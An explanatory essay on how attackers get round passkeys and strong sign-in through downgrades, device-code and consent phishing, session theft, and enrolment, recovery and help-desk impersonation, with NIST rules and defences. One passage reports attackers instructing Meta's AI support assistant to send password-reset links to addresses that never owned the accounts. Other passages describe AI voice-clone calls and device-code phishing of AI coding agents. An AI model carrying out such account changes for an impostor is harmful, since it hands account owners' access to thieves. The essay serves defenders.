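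*Towards a Risk-Cost Model for Financial Adaptive Authentication* (2026) criticises researchers for concentrating on detection accuracy and neglecting the costs of mistakes. It points out that these are especially high when payments can't be reversed, as with cryptocurrency.

Combining signals helps a lot if they are independent. If the bank had two such detectors and acted only when both raised an alarm, it would catch 81 of the 100 frauds and wrongly flag about 100 honest sessions, so 45% of its alarms would be real. In practice, signals overlap. A customer who buys a new phone on holiday has a new device and a new location, and probably types differently too. Two detectors that both react to these changes are little better than one.

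Typing rhythm alone would not work as a fraud alarm. In the same week, even the best program in the password study, set to its equal error rate, would catch 85 frauds but wrongly flag about 146,000 of the million sessions. Typing rhythm can still shift a score slightly when other evidence already points to fraud.

### NIST's limits on biometrics

NIST treats typing cadence, mouse movements and voice patterns as biometrics, along with fingerprints and faces. It lets a service monitor a session using behaviour, but a biometric can count towards authentication only alongside a physical authenticator, such as a phone that holds a key. The service must also offer an alternative that doesn't use biometrics.

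Temoshok and colleagues give several reasons for caution about biometrics. The false match rate measures how often a random stranger passes, not how often someone deliberately imitating the user does. A biometric comparison gives a probability, whereas a code or signature is either right or wrong. Biometric traits aren't secret, since anyone can photograph a face or find a fingerprint on a glass. Few services use the existing methods for cancelling and replacing a stolen biometric. Storing biometrics centrally also creates privacy risks.

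A fingerprint that unlocks a passkey avoids most of these problems, because an impostor would need the phone as well as a copy of the fingerprint. Voice recognition over the telephone doesn't avoid them, because the bank receives only sound.

The guidelines prohibit voice comparison altogether. They give no separate reason, but the ban appears in the passage on detecting fake samples. The general objections apply especially strongly to voice because people leave recordings of their voices online and speak to strangers by telephone, and software can now clone a voice from a recording.

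### Where a voice still works as a password

Britain's tax authority, HMRC, began extending voice recognition across its telephone lines in July 2025, the same month NIST published its ban, which doesn't apply to HMRC. HMRC's *Voice Biometrics Project* (2025) sets out a timetable that started with income tax collected through employers and reached National Insurance in November. Callers who choose to enrol say "my voice is my password" instead of answering security questions.

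HMRC's *Voice Identification Privacy Notice* told customers in February 2025 that voice prints "cannot be replicated or stolen". The claim about theft is more convincing than the claim about replication, because HMRC keeps the stored data in a format that others can't readily use. Someone can still imitate a voice without that data. HMRC says its fraud detection will stop impersonators, but it gives no error rates.

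Banks also use voice recognition. *DRN 6253088*, a Financial Ombudsman Service ruling on a customer's complaint, describes it as one of the ways Halifax can verify customers. Identity Week's *NatWest to change biometric data rules for online banking users* reports that NatWest uses voice or face data to verify people when they access accounts, and that since May 2026 its legal basis for using the data has been its "legitimate interests" instead of customers' consent.

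The best evidence for voice recognition comes from HSBC, which uses it. Finextra's *HSBC's Voice ID prevents £249 million of attempted fraud* reports the bank's own figures, which show telephone banking fraud falling by more than 50% in a year. That is plausible, since the usual alternative is security questions, whose answers a thief can buy or coax out of the customer. But success against thieves using their own voices doesn't show how the system would perform against cloned voices.

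Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025 that accepting a voiceprint was "a crazy thing to still be doing" because AI had "fully defeated" it, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Says AI Has ‘Defeated’ Bank Voice ID Protections*. This is one executive's judgement rather than a measurement, but NIST's ban is consistent with it. American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better* found that banks were reconsidering how far to rely on biometrics.

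Some banks are now exploring tools that analyse a call as it happens and estimate whether the speech is human or generated (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). Banks usually combine these tools with other authentication and fraud monitoring, so the estimate adds to a risk score and does not by itself give the caller access to the account.

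## Whether attackers can get round a key at sign-in

A user who signs in with a passkey has no code to give a caller, but most services that accept passkeys also accept a weaker method. A passkey may therefore protect an account much less when the service doesn't require it. Attackers have tried to get round the key by steering the user to a weaker method, by getting the user to approve a sign-in on somebody else's device, and by stealing the session after a valid sign-in.

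### Steering the user to a weaker method

A downgrade is possible because services usually leave a weaker method switched on for customers who lose or break a key.

Ulqinaku, Assal and colleagues (2021), in *Is Real-time Phishing Eliminated with FIDO?*, examined the 100 most visited websites. Of these, 23 supported FIDO keys, and all 23 let users choose a weaker second factor instead. Most made users register the weaker method before adding a key. The researchers knew of only one exception, Google's Advanced Protection, an opt-in programme that accepts only security keys at sign-in. The count is several years old, but few companies have since made keys mandatory.

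The attack was a relay with one added step. When the real site asked for the key, the fake page asked for it too and threw away the result. The attacker then chose the code option on the real site, and the fake page asked the victim for a code. The victim had already used a password and a key, so the code looked like a third layer of security.

In late 2019 the researchers tested this on 51 people in Zürich and Ottawa, who each played a new employee at a technology company. Participants received a laptop, a phone, a security key and a sheet that explained the key and warned about phishing. They then dealt with 15 emails, four of which led to a fake Google sign-in page. Interviews afterwards established whether they had noticed anything wrong:

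| | Entered their details on the fake page | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed no phishing | 28 (55%) | 1 (2%) |
| Noticed some phishing | 17 (33%) | 5 (10%) |

Of the 51 participants, 45 (88%) entered their details. Ulqinaku and colleagues count only the 28 in the first cell as clearly susceptible and another 18 as potentially so. They were lenient, counting anyone who could name one phishing email or one genuine warning sign as having noticed the phishing. The five who noticed and stayed away relied on clues such as the web address and clumsy wording, which would have helped them just as much without a key. The researchers looked for participants whom the key had protected and found none.

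The 55% figure is a poor forecast for real accounts. Participants were protecting a fictitious company's logins with a device that was new to many of them, and a researcher playing the IT manager had shown them the code app as a backup, which made a request for a code seem more normal. The finding that the key protected nobody is more reliable because it follows from the set-up. The real site would have accepted a code, so the attacker did not need a valid signature from the key.

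Criminals have since tried the same thing with plain persuasion. *Threat actors* (Winterford, 2025) describes Slack messages in which attackers posed as a company's chief executive and told staff not to use Okta's FastPass app. According to Computer Weekly's *Cyber criminals would prefer businesses don't use Okta*, the attackers blamed a fault between FastPass and a new Slack workspace. The messages linked to a relay page. Okta had earlier seen attackers ask privileged users to unplug their security keys, and later saw sign-in pages that made users think their key was defective.

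Okta sells FastPass, so it has a commercial interest in publicising this. Still, if attackers are talking people out of using a method, they probably can't relay it.

Software can also push users from a passkey to a weaker sign-in method. CyberInsider's *New downgrade attack threatens security of FIDO passkeys* reports that a researcher at the security company Proofpoint adapted an existing relay kit to do this. Proofpoint had not seen criminals use the technique when it published its findings. By January 2026, Okta was reporting downgrades of some kind in real attacks.

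In all of these cases the key still works as designed, since the attacker never obtains a signature that the real site would accept. The attacker instead gets an ordinary session, opened with a relayed code.

According to Winterford, a downgrade is possible only if the user has a weaker method enrolled and the company's policy allows that method for the application. An administrator can change the policy to require a phishing-resistant method, and users then can't choose any other, however persuasive the caller. Giving every employee a key doesn't prevent a downgrade if the policy still allows weaker methods.

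### The bypass that Expel withdrew

In July 2025 Expel, a security company that monitors other companies' networks, reported an attack more serious than a downgrade. Nahorney and Overstreet (2025) wrote in *PoisonSeed bypassing FIDO keys to 'fetch' user accounts* that attackers had got past FIDO keys by sending a victim a QR code for signing in with a phone. If true, this would have meant that an attacker far from the victim could get round the Bluetooth proximity check.

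Expel published the claim on 17 July. The next day it changed its description from a bypass to a downgrade (SC Media, 2025), and on 25 July it withdrew the finding. Expel's *An important update (and apology) on our PoisonSeed blog* (2025) explains that the logs showed the attacker passed the password check but failed every later check. The attacker never reached the account, so "downgrade" was also wrong.

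The incident is weak evidence that the proximity check works, because Expel does not say whether the victim scanned the code. But it is no evidence against the check, and the original post is not proof that criminals have broken passkeys, because that claim has been retracted.

Like Okta, a spokesperson quoted in iTnews' *"PoisonSeed" attack does not bypass hardware MFA* concluded that applications should let customers turn off phishable sign-in methods and require FIDO alone.

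### Approving somebody else's device

Requiring a passkey does not help when the user signs in at the real site and, by doing so, lets in an attacker. This is possible because of two sign-in features of OAuth, the standard that lets people give a program access to their account without telling it their password.

One way round a key is device-code phishing. A television or command-line tool may have no convenient way to show a sign-in page, so it displays a short code instead. The user opens the service's page on a phone or laptop, enters the code and signs in, and the service issues a token to the device that requested the code. In device-code phishing, that device belongs to the attacker. Palo Alto Networks' *Browser Threat Brief* describes a campaign in which messages imitating file-sharing services told people to enter a code on Microsoft's genuine device page. Microsoft's system then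 issued the token to the attacker.

The passkey works perfectly throughout. But its signature covers only the site where the user is signing in and says nothing about which device will receive the token. Signing in on a laptop with a passkey on a phone looks similar to the user and differs on exactly this point:

| | Passkey on a phone, used for a laptop | Device code |
|---|---|---|
| What the user is shown | A QR code | A short code to type |
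| Address that the signature covers | The page open on the laptop | The page where the user types the code |
| Check that the two devices are close together | Bluetooth message | None |
| Who receives the session | The laptop that showed the QR code | Whichever device asked for the code |

Common advice doesn't help here either. Banks and employers tell people never to share a code, but in this attack the victim receives one. Checking the address bar only reassures the victim, because the address is genuine.

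Device codes normally expire after 15 minutes, which used to limit the attack. Help Net Security's *AI-enabled device code phishing campaign exploits OAuth flow for account takeover* describes a campaign, seen by Microsoft's researchers, that got around this limit by generating codes automatically as they were needed.

Device-code phishing has spread quickly this year. In its review of the first quarter of 2026, Microsoft described it as an emerging technique, not yet on the scale of other phishing. By September, Microsoft's *Unmasking EvilTokens* (2026) ranked EvilTokens, a device-code service, among the top phishing platforms that criminals can rent, and announced that the company and its partners had disrupted it. On 4 December, Markovic (2026) reported in *Hackers plant rogue devices in Microsoft Entra ID across 305 organizations* that device-code phishing had put 468 rogue devices into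 the sign-in systems of 305 organisations, giving attackers access that survives a password reset.

In the Microsoft reports, attackers use AI to write lures and run the infrastructure, not to speak to victims by telephone. In *The risks of device code authentication for AI coding agents*, Oren and Edry (2026) showed in a laboratory test that the technique also works against coding agents that sign in by device code, using GitHub Copilot's command-line tool as their example.

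The other feature is the consent page, where a user who has signed in at the genuine service decides whether to let an application read their mail or files. In consent phishing, the application belongs to the attacker and usually has a reassuring name. Unit 42's *The Current Landscape of OAuth Attacks* (Kaleli, Marty and colleagues, 2026) points out that these attacks happen after authentication. The stolen tokens therefore get past every second factor and keep working after the victim changes the password or sets up sign-in again. An advisory from IMDA, Singapore's infocomm regulator, also lists persistent access through valid tokens as an effect of device-code phishing. To shut the attacker out, somebody has to revoke the tokens or the application's permission, and a victim who has just changed their password may see no reason to do so.

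Kaleli and colleagues say that OAuth attacks are still less common than ordinary phishing. They mainly recommend that companies stop staff from approving applications with vague or imitative names and send approval requests to an administrator. They also advise companies to keep checking the addresses that receive each registered application's tokens. An administrator of Entra ID, Microsoft's sign-in system for organisations, can block device codes for everyone except the few accounts that need them.

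These settings suit employers. A person with a private email account has no administrator, so the provider has to vet the applications and show clearly on the approval page what access the user is granting.

### Stealing the session after a valid sign-in

A session token usually works for whoever holds it, which is why engineers call it a bearer token. In *DBSC/DPOP as Complementary Technologies to FIDO Authentication*, a paper for the FIDO Alliance, Weeden and Ho (2025) expect criminals to turn to these tokens because passkeys make phishing and stolen passwords less useful.

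A passkey stops only one of the two main ways thieves get tokens, a relay page that copies the token as the real site returns it. Proofpoint attributes the spread of this method to ready-made kits and to services that run the attack for paying customers. Microsoft's *Breaking the code* (2026) analyses one such campaign, from 14 to 16 April, and notes that the technique gets past second factors that are not phishing-resistant. If the service requires a passkey, the relay can't finish the sign-in, so there is no token to copy.

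Malicious software on the user's own computer can instead copy the token from the browser's files or memory after the passkey check is complete. The thief can then use the account until the session ends, but can't sign in again elsewhere, because the token can't be used to make new signatures. Google's *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) states that software alone can't reliably prevent this copying on any operating system.

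Google's answer, which it designed with Microsoft, is to make the copy useless. Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) tie a session to a key that can't leave the computer. Lock (2026), in *Understanding Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)*, sets out the steps:

1. The user signs in as usual, and the server's reply offers a device-bound session.
2. The browser has the computer's security chip create a new pair of keys and sends the public key to the server. The private key stays in the chip.
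3. The server switches the session to a cookie that soon expires.
4. To get the next cookie, the browser has to prove that it still has the private key, by signing with it. The server checks the signature and renews the session.

Users don't see any of this. Ackerman and colleagues add that the browser makes a different key for each session, so websites can't use the keys to track people.

If a cookie lasts 30 days, for example, and a thief copies it at a random moment, it will work for another 15 days on average. If it lasts ten minutes, the thief has about five minutes, less than 1/4,000 as long. That is still enough for some thefts, since the intruders who took Hunt's mailing list needed less than two minutes.

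DBSC would not have protected Hunt, because the attackers relayed the code and signed in themselves, so the session would have been tied to their machine. The binding starts only after sign-in and doesn't verify who signed in, so DBSC can supplement a passkey but not replace it. Google is working on a version that would tie the session to a key the site already trusts. Weeden and Ho describe a similar protection, called DPoP, for the tokens that applications use. DPoP has the same limit, because an attacker who receives a token through a device code can also hold the matching key.

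DBSC also does not remove malicious software, so a thief who controls the victim's computer can still use the session from there. Chromium's *Intent to Ship* (2026), the notice in which Chrome's developers proposed releasing the feature, claims only that DBSC forces such software to act on the device, where it is easier to detect.

Browser support is partial:

| Browser | Status of DBSC |
|---|---|
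| Chrome on Windows | Available, on by default |
| Chrome on macOS | Reaching users gradually since version 147 |
| Chrome on phones | Planned |
| Firefox and Safari | No position from either browser's developers as of February 2026 |

The Windows release of Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) began with Chrome 145, according to Rubery in *Device Bound Session Credentials now available on Windows*. On a Mac, the feature can be missing even from an up-to-date copy of Chrome, because Google has kept some users in a comparison group without it. Helme discovered this when his own tests failed, as he reports in *Device Bound Session Credentials lands in Chrome on macOS*. A browser that doesn't support DBSC ignores the website's offer to use it and carries on with an ordinary cookie, so a website can add the feature safely, but a customer on Firefox gets no protection.

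Websites have to add support too. Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) announced in May that the protection was on for business and personal Google accounts in Chrome on Windows, and that administrators could not turn it off. Report URI, a service that monitors websites for security problems, has offered it at every login since 1 September. Helme (2026), in *We rolled out Device Bound Session Credentials to every Report URI login*, found that 67.7% of active sessions were using it three weeks later. Helme says most of Report URI's users are developers and security professionals, so the share at a bank would probably differ. *Vercel ties login sessions to devices, rolls out AI security reviews* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Vercel, a web-hosting company, began rolling it out in November.

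Google reports a "significant reduction" in session theft where DBSC is in use, but gives no figure. The claim is believable because a copied cookie that soon expires has little resale value.

### Whether the key or the policy failed

Supporters of passkeys reply that nobody in these cases defeated a key, and the published evidence supports them. Ulqinaku and colleagues say that none of their attacks "exploit weaknesses in the FIDO standards". Expel withdrew the one report that seemed to show a real failure, and in device-code phishing the signature is genuine. The failures came from services that accepted something besides the key, or gave a token to a device they had not checked.

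An employer can close off nearly all the ways round a key by requiring keys for every application, blocking device codes, controlling application consent and adopting device-bound sessions as they become available. Requiring keys was enough on its own to protect Cloudflare in 2022.

The reply is less reassuring for a bank or an email provider, which has reasons to keep weaker methods. Ulqinaku and colleagues accept that a service must either keep an alternative to the key or build a recovery process that is no weaker than the key, and that recovery by hand is expensive. A company with 1,000 employees can give each employee two keys and reset accounts in person. A bank with millions of customers can't, so calling its fallback a policy failure assumes that it could afford a better policy.

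Device codes and consent pages are also a design problem, because the victim has followed the recommended advice by using a passkey at the genuine address. Signing in to the page passes NIST's test for phishing resistance, but approving another device there fails it, because the only safeguard is that the user might question where the code came from.

A passkey fully protects an ordinary customer against a relaying caller only if the account accepts no weaker sign-in method. Customers who can turn off text and app codes should do so, after adding a second passkey on another device as a spare.

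## Whether a caller can take over enrolment, recovery or the help desk

A customer who has turned off every weaker sign-in method still needs enrolment, which adds a new sign-in method, such as a new phone, to an existing account, and recovery, which restores access after the usual method is lost. A caller who can't get past a passkey can try either process, or can ring the company's help desk and pretend to be the customer. Strong sign-in may therefore end the attack, or may only move it to the procedures that issue and replace credentials.

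### One account with three ways in

An account is only as secure as the weakest way into it. Suppose a bank gives a customer a passkey but also lets people reset their access by text message or telephone. The success rates below are invented, although one in ten is close to the share of people Heiding and colleagues surveyed who said they might go along with a call about an account problem.

| Way in | What the bank asks for | Attempts that succeed |
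|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sign-in | Passkey | 0 in 1,000 |
| Forgotten-password page | Code sent by text | 100 in 1,000 |
| Help desk | Date of birth, address and a recent payment | 20 in 1,000 |

A caller who tries only the text reset gets into 100 accounts in every 1,000. A caller who tries all three on each customer does slightly better:

1 − (1.00 × 0.90 × 0.98) = 0.118, or 118 accounts in 1,000

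The passkey has not lowered either number. If the bank stops accepting texted codes for resets, the total falls from 118 to 20, and the help desk becomes the weakest way in.

A thief who enrols a device may gain more than a login session. If a bank lets enrolled phones approve payments, the thief's phone can sign them too, and its signatures will be valid.

### Callers who offer to set up a passkey

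Employers are asking staff to set up passkeys, which gives callers a believable reason to ring. On 1 September, Microsoft began prompting everyone who uses text or voice codes on its business sign-in system to register a passkey (Microsoft, 2026). Criminals had started using this pretext months earlier.

Okta has followed one such group, which it calls O-UNC-066, since April 2026. The group has targeted companies in food and drink, technology, healthcare, the car industry, construction and aviation, and extorts money by threatening to publish stolen data. A caller tells an employee to register a new passkey and sends them to a copy of Microsoft's sign-in page. An operator collects the password and whatever second factor the employee supplies, and presumably uses them at once on the real site. The fake site then takes the employee through a fake passkey set-up that registers nothing.

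Okta thinks the imitation keeps the employee occupied while the operator registers a passkey on the real account. Microsoft emails the account's owner whenever someone adds a passkey, but this employee expects that email and has no reason to worry about it.

Okta's evidence for the fake pages is good, because its researchers rebuilt them from the criminals' code. Okta infers the attacker's registration and calls it "likely". It did not see any Microsoft account compromised, because the fake site could not handle companies whose staff sign in to Microsoft through Okta. Okta nevertheless states the registration as fact in separate advice on enrolment.

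In September, Microsoft (2026) reported on similar calls it had been investigating since May. Callers posing as the IT help desk rang employees on their personal phones and said that a passkey or sign-in setting needed an urgent update. Microsoft concluded that the passkey was often only a pretext. Some employees signed in through a relay page, and others entered a device code that gave the attacker's device access to the account. The attacker then typically added a phone number, an authenticator app or a software code generator to it.

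In a log entry that Microsoft published, an attacker's new code generator appeared on an account 2 minutes and 55 seconds after the last recorded use of the owner's own app. Microsoft's logs are strong evidence of what happened inside the accounts, but they reveal little about the calls and can't show whether the caller was a person or an AI agent. The calls went to personal phones that the employers did not monitor, and sometimes the only record of how the intrusion began was an employee's memory.

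Abnormal AI's *iAuthFlow v2 Enrolls Google Passkeys That Survive Password Resets* (2026) describes a phishing kit on sale from $10,000 on a Russian-language crime forum. In the seller's video, the owner of a test Gmail account types a password and an app code into a fake page, even though the account already has a passkey. Six seconds after the sign-in succeeds, the kit has registered another passkey for the attacker. The owner later changes the password, which ends the attacker's session, but the attacker signs back in with the new passkey.

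| | O-UNC-066 | Microsoft's investigation | Phishing kit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Companies in six industries | Employees with Microsoft cloud accounts | A test Gmail account |
| Approach | Phone call | Phone call, often with a texted link | Link to a fake page |
| Evidence | The criminals' code | Sign-in and account logs | The seller's recording |
| What the attacker added | A passkey, by inference | A phone number, app or code generator | A passkey |

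Abnormal AI's analysts did not run the kit or reproduce the attack, and Google may ask for further proof before it adds a passkey to a real account. But the last part of the video is believable because changing a password does not remove a passkey.

A passkey that an intruder adds to an account is more useful to them than a code generator, because it is enough to sign in on its own. A code generator supplies only a second factor, so an intruder who has lost both the session and the password can't sign in with it. Recovering from an intrusion therefore requires deleting any sign-in methods the owner doesn't recognise, as well as changing the password and ending every session.

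In these cases, the attackers first got in through relays, which a required passkey would have stopped, or through device codes, which an administrator can block. They then attacked enrolment to keep that access, so the cases don't prove that passkeys have driven criminals to attack enrolment.

### Calls timed to a password reset

A group that Okta calls O-UNC-067, active since at least June 2026, provides better evidence of displacement. It targets companies that let staff reset their own passwords and that accept a code or push approval as proof of identity. The caller starts a reset on the company's genuine site and persuades the employee to approve it. Okta has not seen the group use a fake sign-in page to take over an account. Using a passkey for daily work does not make an employee safer from this call if the reset page still accepts a weaker proof of identity.

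Okta lists six groups that have used impersonation to attack these procedures, three targeting enrolment and three targeting password resets. It attributes the trend to companies adopting phishing-resistant sign-in, and reports that one in five of the warnings it sent customers in one month concerned passkey-themed phishing sites. Okta sells the policies it recommends in response, and it doesn't publish the number of attacks. Its explanation fits O-UNC-067 well but fits O-UNC-066 less well, because that group still collects passwords and codes.

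According to VPN Central's *Microsoft Entra ID Password Resets Will Soon Require Registered Authentication Methods*, Microsoft planned to stop accepting phone numbers and email addresses from a staff directory for password resets unless the user had registered them, with enforcement from 7 September. This removes outdated contact details that somebody else might control, but a caller can still ask the employee for a code sent to the right phone.

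### Impersonating an employee

A caller can also deceive help-desk staff instead of the employee. *Scattered Spider* (2023, updated July 2025), an advisory by the US agencies FBI and CISA with partners in Canada, Australia and Britain, describes how one criminal group does this. The group collects personal details from social media and leaked databases. Its callers ring the help desk and other employees several times to learn what a password reset requires. They then pose as the employee and persuade help-desk staff to reset the password and move the second factor to a device the group controls.

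Security questions are a poor defence against callers who have prepared in this way. The employee's passkey doesn't help either, because the caller never has to use it.

The group became famous through attacks on two American casino companies in 2023, but the companies have confirmed less than the popular accounts suggest. Caesars Entertainment's *Form 8-K* (2023), a filing with the US securities regulator, attributes the intrusion to social engineering of an outsourced IT support company. The intruders copied a loyalty-programme database that held driving licence or social security numbers for many members. According to a notice from the Maine Attorney General, they first gained access on 18 August and began copying data on about 23 August, so someone who spotted the intrusion on the first day would have had about five days to prevent the theft.

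*MGM Resort's devastating computer hacking* (Palmeri, 2023) reports that MGM Resorts put its lost profits from the attack at $100 million. According to BTW Media, MGM's public filings don't describe exactly how the attackers got in or confirm the best-known account, a ten-minute call to the help desk.

The same caution applies to Marks & Spencer, the British retailer. Irish Examiner's *M&S says April cyberattack caused by 'sophisticated impersonation' of third-party* reports that intruders entered M&S's systems on 17 April 2025, that the company noticed two days later, and that it expected to lose £300 million in operating profit. Archie Norman, the chairman, told MPs that the attackers had used impersonation and that a third party was involved. His account is consistent with a call to an outsourced help desk, but it doesn't establish that there was one.

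Norman also said, according to The Grocer, that about 50,000 people worked for the company and that an attacker needed to be lucky with only one of them. Cheap calls make this worse. If a help desk wrongly grants 2% of fraudulent requests, and each call is independent of the others, 35 calls give the attacker a slightly better than even chance:

1 − 0.98³⁵ = 0.51

A ViKing call cost 39 cents, so 35 calls would cost less than $14. But the calls are not independent if the help desk records refused requests and shares them among its staff, who should then notice a pattern long before the thirty-fifth call.

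Less prominent attacks follow the same pattern. Okta's *Payroll pirates target help desks to siphon employee paychecks* describes callers who ask for a password reset in an employee's name, enrol their own authenticator and then look for the payroll system. New Zealand's NCSC knows of several local organisations whose systems attackers entered through the help desk.

### AI callers and AI help desks

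Google's *How to stop AI voice clones from bypassing your security perimeter* (McWalters, 2026) reports that attackers clone executives' voices from speeches and interviews and use them in urgent calls to help desks. The article draws on Google's threat research and incident-response work but names no victim. A human caller can use a cloned voice, and the article gives no case of an AI agent conducting the whole call alone.

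The closest experimental evidence on AI agents is the ViKing trial, whose participants played secretaries. A third of those who received the strongest warning still disclosed the information the AI caller asked for. Help-desk staff know their procedures better than volunteers with an information sheet, but their job is to help callers.

Many companies judge help desk staff by speed. McWalters argues that measuring average call time pushes staff to hurry identity checks, and recommends dropping the measure for calls about account access. The change has little downside, and the ViKing callers did worse in longer calls.

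Some companies have replaced human help desk staff with software. In spring 2026 attackers took over Instagram accounts through an AI support assistant that Meta had built for locked-out users. The assistant could email password reset links, and it sent them to addresses that had never belonged to the accounts. The breach ran from 17 April until Meta discovered it on 31 May, according to OODA Loop's *Meta Says Thousands of Instagram Accounts Were Breached*. SecurityWeek reports that 20,225 people were potentially affected, which is an upper limit because some may have reset their own passwords.

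Krebs on Security (2026) quotes Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the telecommunications company Lumen, who compared the assistant to human support staff and said chatbots are just as eager to help and as easy to trick. Meta disagrees in its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, where it maintains that the assistant worked as intended and that separate code, because of a bug, did not compare the new email address with the one on the account.

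Meta has an interest in keeping the blame away from its AI, but its explanation fits the video that Krebs on Security describes, in which the attacker told the assistant to link the account to a new address and didn't have to argue. Whether or not that explanation is right, the company should put the check in ordinary code that the assistant can't override. An AI help desk built that way could be harder to manipulate than a human one, because it couldn't make exceptions.

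Meta and the attackers agree that accounts with a second factor were not taken over, even if that factor was only a texted code. The reset replaced the password but left the second factor in place, so the attackers still could not log in. A help desk that resets both in one call removes that protection.

### NIST's rule for adding a new way to sign in

NIST's guidelines cover both enrolment and recovery. The enrolment rule relies on three assurance levels. A password alone reaches level 1. Two factors reach level 2, whether they are a password and a texted code or a passkey that checks a fingerprint. Level 3 requires a key in hardware that software can't copy. Before NIST lets a service add an authenticator, the user must sign in at a minimum level:

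required level = the lower of the highest level the account can reach and the highest level at which the new authenticator will be used

| Account's highest level | New authenticator | Required level | What an impostor needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (password only) | Passkey, level 2 | 1 | The password |
| 2 (password and texted code) | Passkey, level 2 | 2 | The password and a relayed code |
| 3 (hardware key, with codes still allowed) | Passkey, level 2 | 2 | The password and a relayed code |
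| 3 (hardware key) | Second hardware key, level 3 | 3 | Use of the existing key |

In the first row, anyone with the password can register a passkey and from then on holds a better credential than the owner does. The previous edition of the rules, reproduced in OpenID Foundation Japan's *Authenticator Lifecycle Management*, also let a password-only account gain a second factor after a password sign-in, but it only recommended telling the owner. The 2025 edition makes that notice compulsory. The rules allow the upgrade because people who have only a password could otherwise never move to anything better by themselves.

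One critic of the 2025 rule has proposed three alternative amendments. A service could demand a sign-in at least as strong as the authenticator being added. It could accept the new authenticator but rate it no higher than the session that added it. Or it could check the person's identity again, to a standard that matches the new authenticator.

Requiring an equally strong sign-in before adding an authenticator would keep password-only customers at level 1. Repeating the identity check is also a problem, because under NIST's rules an account that can reach only level 1 has never had one, so the service has no earlier evidence to compare. Rating the new authenticator at the level of the session in which it was added looks the most workable. A thief who added a passkey could then reach only what the password already opened, and an honest customer's passkey would still defeat a relay despite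 its low rating.

None of the three amendments changes the second or third row of the table. A caller who relays a password and a code has signed in at level 2, which is as high as the level of the passkey being added, so a rule that compares levels would allow the caller to add it. To stop that caller, the service has to check whether the sign-in was phishing-resistant, which level 2 does not require.

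NIST also sets rules for the codes that connect a new device to an account. When the new authenticator is on a different device from the one already signed in, the customer transfers a binding code between them. The code works once and expires within ten minutes. It needs at least 40 bits of randomness if the customer also enters an identifier such as a username, and 112 bits if not. Forty bits fit into eight letters and digits, which a customer can read out over the phone. Temoshok and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker may trick someone into using a binding code or handing one over. They consider a QR code from a trusted, signed-in session safer, because it usually contains the service's address and the customer is less likely to enter it on a fake page.

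### Requiring a strong factor for every change

Employers can go further than NIST by setting an account-management policy, which defines what someone must prove before changing an account's sign-in methods. The weakest setting Okta compares lets anyone reach the reset page from any network and confirm a change with any factor. Requiring an additional check, or accepting requests only from trusted networks, stops opportunists, but a determined caller can still pick the easiest of the accepted checks.

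The strongest setting accepts only a phishing-resistant factor for any change. A new employee receives a security key that the company has already registered and uses it to add all other factors, so a caller has nothing to ask for. For the rare employee who has no working key, Okta suggests checking government identity documents and testing that a live person is presenting them.

This works only if each employee has at least two strong authenticators on separate devices, so that anyone who loses one can use another to enrol a replacement. Okta notes that installing its app on a second device costs nothing extra. If employees have enough spares, a company can remove the "forgot password" link. Employees who don't yet have two strong authenticators can start under looser rules, such as adding a device only from the office network, and move to the strict rule once they do.

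Okta accepts that its weakest setting may suit some services for consumers, which have less control than an employer over the devices people own.

### Notices, waiting periods and second approvers

NIST requires a service to notify the account's owner after every enrolment or recovery, through a channel separate from the one used to make the change. The service must support at least two notification addresses, and each message must explain what to do if the owner didn't make the change. These notices help against an intruder who works unseen, but much less against a caller who has told the owner to expect one, as in Okta's account of O-UNC-066. The intruder may also choose the new passkey's name, so a familiar name in the message is little evidence that the passkey is legitimate. If the notice gave the type of device and the place it was registered from, the owner could check those details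 against the caller's story.

A notice also arrives after the change, and in the kit seller's recording the attacker needed six seconds. A waiting period makes the warning more useful, because the owner can cancel the change before it takes effect. An owner who still trusts the caller will let the time run out, though a day's delay at least gives them a chance to mention the call to a colleague or the real help desk.

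NIST sets no general waiting period, but some recovery methods impose one. A recovery code must expire within ten minutes if the service texts it, 24 hours if it emails it, and 21 days if it posts it within the contiguous United States. The posted code is the hardest for a caller to exploit, even though it lasts the longest. A caller can trigger a text and get the customer to read out the code in the same conversation. With a posted code, the caller has to ring back days later, after the customer has read an unexpected letter from the bank.

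If a request needs a second approver, a thief has to deceive two people. If each would wrongly approve one fraudulent request in 50, and they judge independently, both would approve one in 2,500. They often won't judge independently, because the second person may simply trust the first. Attackers can also pose as colleagues. In some of the cases Microsoft investigated, they sent internal messages from accounts they had already taken over. The second approver should therefore phone the employee on a number already in the company's records.

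Private customers can have something similar. NIST lets people name recovery contacts, trusted associates who receive the recovery code on their behalf. It allows up to 24 extra hours for the contact to pass on the code, and in that time the contact can ask why the customer needs it.

### People who have lost every device

All of these defences are hardest on a customer who has lost their only phone. This customer can't use an existing strong factor to authorise a new one, may not receive notices, and needs access soon. The bank also can't tell their request from a thief's.

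A bank checked the customer's identity when it opened the account, so it can check it again before restoring access. NIST recommends that services with such records offer this form of recovery. At the highest level of identity checking, NIST requires a comparison with a fingerprint or other biometric that staff collected in person. A cloned voice doesn't help a thief pass a document check at a branch counter, and an AI agent can't attend one. But customers who are ill, live far away or are abroad may struggle to reach a branch, and a customer whose bag was stolen may have lost their identity documents along with their phone.

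A waiting period is less burdensome, but the burden depends on what the bank restricts. Suppose a bank handles 100,000 recoveries a year, 200 of them by thieves. If it locks every account for two days, honest customers lose 199,600 days of access, or about 1,000 days for each thief. The burden is much smaller if the bank restores ordinary use at once and delays only payments to new payees. If one honest customer in 20 needs to make such a payment within the two days, the delay affects 4,990 people, about 25 for each thief. This narrower restriction still protects most of the money, provided the bank also delays changes to the payment limits and the list of trusted payees.

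Email and social media providers often never checked a customer's identity, so they can't repeat the check during recovery. For those accounts, NIST allows recovery only through a saved code, a code sent to an address already on the account, or a recovery contact. A customer who set up none of these and has lost the phone number and email address cannot recover the account under the rules, so companies feel pressure to relax them. Krebs on Security cites a report that recovering a locked Instagram account can take weeks, a delay that Meta's assistant was presumably meant to shorten.

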